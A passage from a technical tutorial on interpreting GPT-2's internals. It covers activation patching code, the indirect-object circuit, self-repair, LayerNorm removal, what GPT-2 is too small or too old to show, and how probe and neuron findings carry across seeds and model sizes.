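    for k in range(12):
        for t in range(clean.input_ids.shape[1]):
            def patch(module, args):
                h = args[0].clone()
                h[:, t] = source.hidden_states[k][:, t]
                return (h,) + args[1:]
            handle = lm.transformer.h[k].register_forward_pre_hook(patch)
            restored = (score(lm(**corrupt)) - low) / (high - low)
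            handle.remove()
            print(k, t, round(restored, 2))
```

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean answer. You can test the code by patching state 0. The two sentences differ there only at the second name, so patching that position must give 1 and patching any other position must give 0.

At later states, the effect should move from the second name to the final " to", which shows roughly where attention carries the information across. Patching a state can't show which heads are responsible, because it replaces the whole running sum of what earlier heads and MLPs added. If patching the final token starts to have an effect between states 7 and 8, the cause could be any of the 12 heads or the MLP in the block between them. Finding the heads responsible requires patching each head's output separately.

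Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of a patch also affects what it can reveal. Inserting clean states into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while inserting corrupted states into a clean run tests whether the original states were necessary. If two heads must both work, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, and corrupting only one doesn't break it.

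Patching finds only what differs between the two sentences. If the sentences differ by swapping "John" and "Mary", patching can't detect a component that encodes that the answer should be a name, because the answer is a name in both sentences.

Patching only a probe's direction instead of the whole state can give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows on this same task that such a patch can change the answer through a normally inactive pathway, even when the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction.

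### The 26-head circuit for indirect objects

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which heads in GPT-2 small perform the task. They generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives the model's accuracy as 79.7%, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if no other token scores higher.)

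"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output using path patching. Path patching changes one head's output but lets the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's queries, while every other head keeps its original output. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The paper found 26 heads in seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 in `h[9]`, counting both from 0.

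| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final " to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
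| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over if the name movers fail |

Together they carry out a short algorithm:

1. Find the names in the sentence: John, Mary, John.
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
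3. Output the one that is left.

The evidence for the roles of individual heads is often good. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Reversing the position signal alone changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal alone lowered it only to 1.77. Much of the circuit therefore relies on where a name occurs in the sentence.

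Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They switched off a head by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They wrote F for the average logit difference, M for the whole model and C for the circuit.

**Faithfulness** measures how well the circuit works alone. With all other heads switched off, the circuit's logit difference, F(C), was within 0.46 of the full model's, F(M), so the circuit kept 87% of it. However, all the MLPs were still running, and the model fails without the ones after the first block. The paper doesn't explain what these later MLPs contribute.

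**Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit, this gap should be small:

**|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|**

If a model had two identical circuits in parallel, either one would be faithful, but removing it would reveal the other. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but the circuit fails this test because a search for the worst subset found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

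**Minimality** means that every head is needed. For each of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing the head itself changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

Faithfulness was the least informative test. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head version, yet it did worse on completeness tests using random subsets and whole classes of heads. If the model detects a repeated name, as the account holds, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should cause errors, and it did. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when "John" was repeated instead.

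*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives partial support using a different method. It tested 28,512 possible links between GPT-2 small's heads and kept 1,051. When it grouped the linked heads, two of the three name movers were in the same community as all the induction heads it had identified. Head 4.11 ranked as the strongest source for every induction head's keys.

### Backup heads and other self-repair

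When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before began copying the name, and the negative heads suppressed it less. A researcher who ran only this test could have concluded that the name movers were irrelevant.

The name "backup" may wrongly suggest that these heads exist to take over when others fail. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that backup heads also move names in ordinary text when no other heads have been disabled. The backup heads may respond to the same signal as the name movers, which normally act first and cancel it.

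Rushing and Nanda looked for such compensation on general text in several model families, including GPT-2. They compared a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with how much that logit dropped when they replaced the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 directly but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Many late heads showed this, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and some removals improved the prediction.

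Self-repair is usually incomplete, so removing an important head still tends to have some effect. When removing a head has no effect, a researcher can also measure the head's direct effect, remove similar heads together, or insert the head's clean output into a corrupted run. The same caution applies to editing a probe's direction, since a later block may recompute the property.

### How LayerNorm changes the effect of an edit

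Part of the compensation involves no other head. Removing a vector that points roughly the same way as the rest of the state lowers the standard deviation that the final LayerNorm divides by, so everything left grows. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct token's logit, for a head with nothing but the final LayerNorm after it, as:

**Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect**

S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, the logit is relative to the average token, and Δdirect is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if the logit is 15, Δdirect is −0.5 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Across models, they estimate that LayerNorm offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect.

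Because layer norm rescales the hidden state, the same vector has a larger effect on GPT-2's output when the state's norm is small. Setting a head's output to zero tends to disturb the norm most, so it's better to replace the output with the same head's output on another text or to hold layer norm's divisor at its original value.

### GPT-2 models without LayerNorm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the problem from all four GPT-2 sizes. They replaced the changing divisor with a constant, its average over many tokens, which makes the whole step linear. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they converted one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned on OpenWebText in between, for 300 to 800 steps in total. These are the losses on a filtered version of the Pile, a public text collection:

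| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

GPT-2 XL's loss rose by about 0.03, so it gave the correct next token about 2.5% less probability on average. For the large model, most of the increase came from the fine-tuning, not from removing LayerNorm. On the unfiltered Pile, however, XL's loss jumped to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can do without it, which fits the evidence better.

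The clearest gain from removing LayerNorm is in direct logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by the unembedding to estimate its direct effect. The method assumes that LayerNorm's divisor stays the same when the head is removed. In the original GPT-2 small, the estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect. Without LayerNorm, the error is zero.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of many patches at once. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 indirect-object prompts and found the same errors with and without LayerNorm, which many researchers had blamed for them. The errors presumably come from the remaining nonlinear steps, in attention and the MLPs.

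The new models also differ internally from the originals. In the new version of GPT-2 medium, the first token's state no longer grows many times longer than the others, and some neurons that regulated the original model's confidence no longer have any effect. The new models are useful for developing methods, but a circuit found in one still needs to be tested in the original GPT-2.

### Tracing how a probe's direction is built

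Interventions test what happens after a hidden state. Researchers can also work backwards and ask which components put the property there. In GPT-2 this is partly simple arithmetic, because the state is a sum and a linear probe can be applied to each term. For a probe on state 8:

**w · h(8) = w · h(0) + contributions of 96 heads + contributions of 8 MLPs + a constant**

Each head's output is a weighted sum over source tokens, so its contribution to the probe's score can be divided among those tokens. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this linearity to divide a probe's decision among heads and then among source tokens. For "The keys to the old cabinet", this could show that one head contributes most of the plural score at " cabinet" and that its contribution comes from " keys". Patching that head's output would test whether GPT-2's prediction of "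 are" depends on it.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace a probe's score further back, through the MLPs. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, which approximates the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned features, and trace how earlier features contribute to the score. They then trace the model's next-token logit in the same way and compare the two sets of features. Their experiments use Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

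For toxicity in Gemma, deleting the features found only in the probe's trace cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next tokens. Deleting those found only in the logit's trace changed every next token and left the score at 101.8. Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms detect the concept and choose the word. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Deleting the probe's features changed 25% of next tokens in Gemma, and in Llama it had almost no effect on the probe's score.

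The toxicity result also covers only the prediction of one token, and showing that a model doesn't use a property there is much easier than showing that it never uses it. In one of the paper's examples, a report quotes an abusive message and continues "The platform", after which the model may predict "removed". Features that detect abuse could have no effect on that word and still affect a later sentence.

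## What GPT-2 is too small or too old to show

Probes, lenses and interventions can only explain behaviour that a model has. GPT-2 may be the wrong model for a question because it can't do the task, its design differs from current models', or OpenAI never trained it to behave in the way under study. A larger GPT-2 may manage a task that GPT-2 small can't, and a researcher can train the model further, but neither changes the design.

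### Tasks that GPT-2 small can't do

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for interpretability methods and reports how well four models do its tasks. The first figure in each cell is how often the model's most likely continuation was correct. The figure in brackets is the model's accuracy when only the listed answers are compared, so a model isn't marked wrong for preferring an unrelated word.

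| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 92% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 83% (100%) | 71% (100%) |
| Multiple choice, answer in the prompt | 6% (30%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 92% (92%) |
| Addition, up to two digits | 0% | 37% | 65% | 96% |
| Subtraction, up to two digits | 10% | 29% | 43% | 88% |
| School science, easy | 3% (23%) | 73% (73%) | 79% (79%) | 93% (93%) |
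| School science, harder | 3% (23%) | 58% (58%) | 59% (60%) | 79% (79%) |

The multiple-choice questions require no outside knowledge. One prompt contains the statement that a box is brown, a question about what colour a box is, and four colours lettered A to D. GPT-2 small only has to match the colour to its letter. It scored 30% on 50 questions. Guessing would score 25% on average, with a standard error of six points, so there is no sign that the model can do this.

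Size is probably only part of the explanation. Qwen-2.5 0.5B has about four times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, a small gap by current standards, and it answered all of these questions correctly. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 "may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms" from larger models trained on more data. This warning applies even to the indirect-object task, where all four models rank the right name first every time, because models with equal scores may still use different mechanisms.

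Mueller and colleagues say that a model should do well on both the original prompts and the altered ones used for patching. Qwen-2.5 0.5B's score fell from 100% to 52% when random letters such as E, Z, F and L replaced A to D.

### Properties that appear only in larger models

Small models may also lack the information that a probe is meant to find. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested in-context bindings, which are links that the prompt sets up. Their prompts assign a task to each of several entities, add distracting words, and then ask for one entity's task. With six entities, a random guess among the listed tasks is right 16.7% of the time.

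Linear probes trained on a middle layer of five Pythia models ended at or barely above the baseline in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, the probes reached 65% to 71%.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also report that probe accuracy rose during training in two sizes of OLMo 2, but they advise caution. Their release omits the code for those results, so nobody can check how they chose the layer or built the trials. The run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo had only six checkpoints and showed no trend. The smallest OLMo 2 has 1 billion parameters, so researchers can't use the family to study smaller models.

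They didn't test GPT-2. By parameter count, GPT-2 small and medium would fall below the threshold, large in the gap, and XL above it. But parameter count is a rough guide when comparing model families. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that Pythia-160M had no measurable circuit for continuing a repeated sequence, whereas the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small includes four heads that do this.

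Other properties have higher thresholds:

- **Giving in to a user who pushes back.** In Qwen models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that a linear probe's score stays flat up to 3 billion parameters and then jumps, reaching 0.778 at 7 billion. It was slightly lower at 14 billion, perhaps because that model gave in too rarely to provide many examples.
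- **Properties of the model's situation**, such as whether someone is evaluating it and how expert its audience is. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average probe accuracy of 0.63 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.85 at 14 billion and almost 1.00 at 30 billion. Below about 10 billion, some of the six properties were at chance. Size wasn't enough by itself, since a Llama 4 model averaged only 0.74.

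The model size needed for informative hidden states therefore depends on the property being studied. A probe can read a word's inflection from GPT-2 small, but it can't read some of these properties even from GPT-2 XL.

A successful probe on a model that fails the task can also be misleading. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained a model on numbers written in base 8 and probed it for each number's remainder after division by 8. Probes also found this remainder in an untrained model, which isn't surprising because the remainder is the number's last digit. Probes on a Pythia-160M with random weights also scored well above chance on the same task. Someone who probed GPT-2 for arithmetic it can't do could easily get a good score that reflects only the digits in the prompt.

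### How the design has changed

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* describe the models' design in detail, so the smaller one is convenient to compare with GPT-2.

| Part | GPT-2 small | gpt-oss-20b | Findings it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
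| Position | Learned vector added to state 0 | Rotation of queries and keys | Probes for position; the odd state of the first token |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Anything that relies on centring each vector |
| MLP | Two matrices | Three matrices, with a gate | What makes a single neuron active |
| MLPs per block | One, used for every token | 32 experts, 4 used per token | Lists of important neurons; MLP contributions |
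| Attention heads | 12, each with its own keys and values | 64 sets of queries sharing 8 sets of keys and values | Circuits; the effect of removing a head |
| Reach of attention | All earlier tokens | 128 tokens in every second block | The depth at which information arrives |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 131,072 tokens | Any claim about long documents |

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's starting state, so a probe can read position from state 0. Rotary models instead rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. Their state 0 contains only the token, so any position information in later states must have come from the blocks.

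The cause of attention sinks that researchers found in GPT-2 can't be the cause in Llama. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink in GPT-2 small to the first position's embedding and the learned offsets in the queries. Llama models have no position embeddings and, as *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) notes, no such offsets. Yet Adler and colleagues found that the first position receives more attention in Llama than in GPT-2.

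**Normalisation.** RMSNorm skips the step of subtracting the mean. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) gives the formula, where g is the learned gain and ε a tiny constant:

**RMSNorm(x) = g × x / √(mean of the squared coordinates + ε)**

GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a state's 768 numbers before rescaling them, while the RMSNorm used in newer models only rescales. With gains of 1 and no offsets, LayerNorm turns both (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), while RMSNorm turns the first into about (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) and the second into about (0.91, 1.00, 1.08). Subtracting the mean from a GPT-2 state therefore doesn't affect what later blocks compute or what the model predicts, but in an RMSNorm model it changes both.

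Models also differ in where they normalise. GPT-2, Pythia and gpt-oss normalise the input to each attention or MLP step. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), OLMo 2 and 3 normalise after the step instead, and also normalise queries and keys. The growth in vector length that researchers measured in GPT-2 may look quite different in the OLMo models.

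**MLPs.** A GPT-2 neuron responds to one direction in its input, and its output never falls below about −0.17. A gated neuron multiplies two values, each with its own direction, so its output can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A description such as "this neuron is active in quotations" may then cover only half of what the neuron does. In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron also contributes nothing to tokens that the model sends to other experts, so a researcher who averages its activity over a text has to record which tokens it ran on.

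**Shared keys and values.** In gpt-oss-20b, each group of eight query heads shares one set of keys and values. Removing one set of values therefore affects eight heads, while in GPT-2 it affects only one.

*Prompt Geometry* (2026) studies GPT-2 small and Qwen3-0.6B and argues that both share the basic structure of current frontier models, including the residual stream and the linear unembedding. Raschka also remarks on how similar recent models are to GPT-2. The comparison is fair for gpt-oss, but some models from 2026 differ more from GPT-2.

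*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family that replaces the residual connection with hyper-connections, which keep several streams for each token and mix them. *cmHC* (2026) tests a version with four streams in models of up to 300 billion parameters. With four streams, a token's hidden state is four vectors, so a researcher has to choose one or combine them. Much of the analysis of GPT-2 also depends on the last state being a plain sum of what each step added, which is no longer true in these models. In Solar Open 2, three out of every four attention layers use linear attention, which has no softmax weights, so those layers don't have the usual grid of attention weights to inspect. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also says the model has no position encoding at all.

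### What OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 to do

GPT-2's training text is mostly English and stops at December 2017, so the model can't be used to study how models recall later events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. It was also trained on little text by current standards. OpenWebText, the public imitation of its training set, has about 9 billion tokens, while OLMo 2 and 3 trained on 5.9 trillion, roughly 650 times as many. Stanford's copies of GPT-2 went through the same text about 23 times, but that still came to only 209 billion tokens.

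More importantly for many current questions, GPT-2 had no post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant. It therefore has no trained refusals or default persona. If a prompt introduces a helpful assistant, GPT-2 may continue with polite, helpful sentences, and a researcher might find a direction in its hidden states that tracks this behavior. But that direction would represent a character in the text, just as other directions might represent a pirate or a lawyer.

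Long written reasoning is missing too. OpenAI lists instruction following, tool use and written chains of thought among the abilities of gpt-oss. Researchers now study such reasoning directly:

- *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) takes eleven models in matched pairs, with and without reasoning training, and predicts a problem's difficulty from the hidden states, both before the model answers and as it writes its solution.
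- *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses the hidden states of Qwen3-4B-Thinking to detect behaviours in its reasoning, such as testing a hypothesis or admitting uncertainty.

Neither study is possible with GPT-2. When prompted to think step by step, it produces more text in the style of a web page, and its 1,024-token context window would leave little room for a long solution anyway.

Post-training can also change a base model's existing hidden states. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through its public stages. After the first round of instruction tuning, binding errors fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, and probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. In an OLMo 3 model that went through reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe trained on the starting model fell from 86% to 71%, while the accuracy of new probes trained at each stage fell only to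 79%. Each result comes from a single run, so we can't tell which part of the training was responsible. But the results suggest that a probe direction from a base model such as GPT-2 may not fit an assistant, even one built from the same base.

### What GPT-2 can still show

Researchers have already studied grammar, copying, position and word meaning successfully in GPT-2 small, so these limits don't rule out work on those subjects. The old design is often an advantage there, because every token passes through the same MLPs and each head has its own keys and values. Raschka still recommends GPT-2 as the first architecture to learn because it has so few extra features.

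GPT-2's size also allows exact calculations. Mueller and colleagues patched every connection in a model separately, which was practical for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B but too slow for the two larger models. They scored the resulting circuits by their average distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best. On GPT-2, exact patching scored 0.02 and beat every other method. On Qwen it scored 0.49, not far from the 0.72 of randomly chosen circuits. They ran it on fewer examples than the other methods, which may partly explain the Qwen result. Even so, someone who had tested only GPT-2 would have concluded that exact patching was the best method.

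A simpler design doesn't guarantee simpler circuits, either. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time until performance on a task had dropped by 80%. In Pythia, which like GPT-2 gives each head its own keys and values, this took two to five removals on the indirect-object task and 50 to 135 on a shared set of facts. In Qwen2.5, whose heads share keys and values, it took one removal on each task at every size up to 7 billion parameters.

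Venkatesh concludes that sharing concentrates circuits, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer. Another possible explanation is that removing the decisive head damaged everything the model does, since in the two larger Qwen models that head was in the first block for both tasks. Measuring the damage on ordinary text would help settle this. Until someone does, it's uncertain whether GPT-2's mechanisms are easier to isolate than those of a larger modern model, or just take less compute to search for.

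### A test to run first

Before extracting any hidden states, measure whether GPT-2 can do the task. This function returns the best of the listed options and the model's top choice overall, using the tokenizer and model loaded earlier:

```python
def check(prompt, options):
    inputs = tok(prompt, return_tensors="pt")
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = lm(**inputs).logits[0, -1]
    scores = [logits[tok.encode(o)[0]].item() for o in options]
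    best = options[scores.index(max(scores))]
    return best, tok.decode([logits.argmax().item()])

print(check("The keys to the old cabinet", [" are", " is"]))
```

The options have to begin with different tokens, because the function scores only the first token of each.

1. Write at least 100 prompts with known answers. With four options, guessing scores 25% with a standard error of about four points, so a score below 34% could easily be luck.
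2. Phrase each prompt as text to continue. "The box is brown. The color of the box is" gives GPT-2 a fairer chance than lettered options. If it succeeds, the study can be about copying a colour, though not about multiple choice.
3. Run the altered prompts that you plan to use for patching.
4. If GPT-2 small fails, try the larger versions.

If the score is still at chance, don't probe for the mechanism.

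When a model succeeds only some of the time, however, a researcher can study why it fails by comparing its failures with its successes. For example, when Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated their binding experiment with separate code, Pythia-1.4B answered correctly 61% of the time, and a probe recovered the right answer in 95% of the trials that the model got wrong.

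## Checking whether a result holds in other and larger models

A result on GPT-2 small describes one set of trained weights. Suppose a probe on state 8 correctly classifies the subject of "The keys to the old cabinet" as plural, and an edit along the probe's direction makes " are" less likely. To find out whether this is true of language models in general, a researcher has to repeat the study on other models, preferably starting with those most like the original. If the result disappears when only the random seed changes, there is no need to rent hardware to test a 70-billion-parameter model.

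| Comparison | What changes | Models to use |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Starting weights and usually the order of the training text | Stanford's five copies each of GPT-2 small and medium; ten seeds for each of five small Pythia sizes |
| Another GPT-2 size | Width and depth | GPT-2 medium, large and XL |
| Another family, similar size | Design, training text, tokenizer | Pythia-160M |
| A much larger model | All of these, and what the model can do | Gemma, Llama, Qwen |

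Stanford trained its copies of GPT-2 on a different text collection from OpenAI's, so they differ from the original in data as well as seed. Comparing the copies with one another isolates the effect of the seed.

It also helps to decide beforehand whether a method, a qualitative pattern or a number is supposed to carry over. On the evidence so far, methods carry over well, patterns fairly well, and numbers badly. A method such as activation patching may work on a new model even if it gives a different result there. An example of a pattern is subject number becoming easier to read towards the middle of the network, and an example of a number is 97% accuracy at half depth.

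### Five senses of "the same mechanism"

Two models can share a mechanism in one respect and differ in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five respects. The examples here apply them to an imaginary head that passes on the number of the subject:

| Sense | What a claim would look like |
|---|---|
| Function | Both models have a head that copies the subject's number to the last token |
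| Position | The head is about two-thirds of the way through both networks |
| Development | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens of training in both |
| Relation | In both, the head supplies information to the heads that choose the verb |
| Configuration | In both, the head's weights occupy a similar region of weight space |

Trott thinks two mechanisms probably only have to match in function to count as the same, though matching in the other senses makes the case more convincing. A head's number within its layer isn't on the list because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary. Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small moves names, but that is no reason to expect head 9.6 of another model to do the same.

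Trott tested position and development on heads that attend to the previous token. Each head's score is the average attention that a token gives to the token just before it:

**score = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over tokens i = 2 to n**

Here A(i, i − 1) is the attention weight from token i to token i − 1, and n is the number of tokens. The study ran nine seeds of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training on ten English stories.

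Strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. The curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear. In larger models, the curves started rising slightly earlier, rose slightly more steeply and peaked slightly higher.

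The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, their positions had little in common beyond some tendency towards the middle layers. The positional results also changed when Trott measured each head's score relative to its attention to the current token, whereas the timing results didn't. Trott didn't test whether the models' predictions depend on these heads, so the experiment provides little evidence about their function.

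*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same combination in attention heads that help Pythia-14M interpret ambiguous words. The ability developed in much the same way with every random seed, but the layer containing the key heads varied. A claim like "layer 3 resolves ambiguity" may therefore not hold if the same model is retrained on the same text with a different seed.

### Another seed

Probing results hold up well when the seed changes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They trained probes for seven properties, including part of speech, grammatical dependencies and sentiment. Scores were similar across seeds and rose at similar points in training across model sizes. But each probe used a learned mixture of all the layers, so the results don't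 show that the same layer contained the information every time.

Two of the ten seeds at 410 million parameters were outliers on standard tests, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. A researcher with only two seeds, one of them an outlier, would see that the models disagreed but could not tell which was unusual.

Models trained from different seeds also gave different answers to individual questions, even when their accuracy was nearly the same. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it settled at about 0.5. An explanation of why GPT-2 gets a particular sentence wrong may therefore not apply to a model trained from another seed, even if the two have the same error rate.

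Single neurons match much less often than probe scores do. Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons of Stanford's five GPT-2 medium models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in another model whose activity correlated with it most. Some correlation will turn up by chance among so many candidates, so they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons:

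**excess correlation = average over the other four models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)**

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" counts a neuron as universal if its average correlation with the most similar neurons in models trained from other random seeds exceeds a random baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold the paper acknowledges is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. One explanation the paper offers is that larger models have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small and has a much lower share, so size can't be the only cause.

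The universal neurons are often easy to describe. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded most to the letter itself and second most to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to plurals, medical text, or a comma in the previous token.

Almost none of the individual neurons had a match in another seed, but the distribution of certain types of neurons across layers was far more consistent. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the scores of a related set of tokens become increasingly common. At the very end, neurons that lower such scores are more common. All five seeds had this pattern, and five models from another family, Pythia, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly had it too.

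Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used 5 million tokens to follow the GPT-2 small copies through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% one quarter of the way into training to 5.71% at three quarters. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because here they counted matches with one other model at a time instead of averaging over four.

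Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed predictions a great deal, while switching off all the others changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe, since the others make up about 94% of the neurons. The comparison group may have been smaller than the description suggests. Until someone clears this up, the result is weak evidence that predictions depend mostly on universal neurons.

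### Why hidden states can agree when neurons don't

Probes work equally well across seeds even if only a few per cent of neurons have a match. This is possible because a probe on the residual stream reads the sum of what many neurons and heads have added, and different contributions can add up to the same total.

Take two imaginary models that represent whether a noun is plural and whether it is animate. Model A has one neuron for each property. A1 adds (1, 0) for plural nouns, and A2 adds (0, 1) for animate nouns. Model B has a neuron for each combination:

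| Noun | Active in model A | Active in model B | Added to the state in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, animate ("dogs") | A1 and A2 | B1 | (1, 1) |
| Plural, inanimate ("keys") | A1 | B2 | (1, 0) |
| Singular, animate ("dog") | A2 | B3 | (0, 1) |
| Singular, inanimate ("key") | None | None | (0, 0) |

The two models' hidden states are identical, so one probe for plurals works on both. But if the four kinds of noun are equally common, the best correlation between any neuron in A and any neuron in B is only 0.58. After subtracting a realistic baseline, none of these neurons would count as universal.

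Two models' states can also contain the same information along different axes. If model B's 768 coordinates were a random rotation of model A's, the correlation between a coordinate in A and one in B would typically be a few hundredths, but a linear probe newly trained on B would do as well as one trained on A. Gurnee and colleagues review earlier research, mostly on vision models, which found that some networks learn the same subspaces but different basis vectors within them.

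Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared how stable heads and hidden states are across copies of a model trained with different random seeds. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch with five seeds, and 2-, 4- and 8-layer models with 50 seeds per design. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy, then averaged this similarity over copies. In one 8-layer design, the layer average fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again near the last layer. The residual stream was considerably more stable than the heads.

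The middle layers of GPT-2 small contain most of the induction and S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit, so these heads are the least likely to have close counterparts in another model. Bali and colleagues also found that in deeper layers, the unstable heads were often the more influential ones, so a researcher can't dismiss them as unimportant. Agreement between models dropped as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so a comparison on short sentences probably makes two models look more alike than they are. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights a little at each step, made heads more consistent across seeds.

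These findings are mostly reassuring for results about hidden states. A result about particular heads or neurons needs a comparison across models trained with different random seeds before anyone generalises from it.

### Moving a probe to another model

A probe for GPT-2 small has 768 weights, but a hidden state of GPT-2 medium has 1,024 numbers, so the weights can't be copied directly from one to the other. Copying them between two GPT-2 small models trained from different seeds would run without an error, but the result would be meaningless because training doesn't tie coordinate 138 in one model to coordinate 138 in the other.

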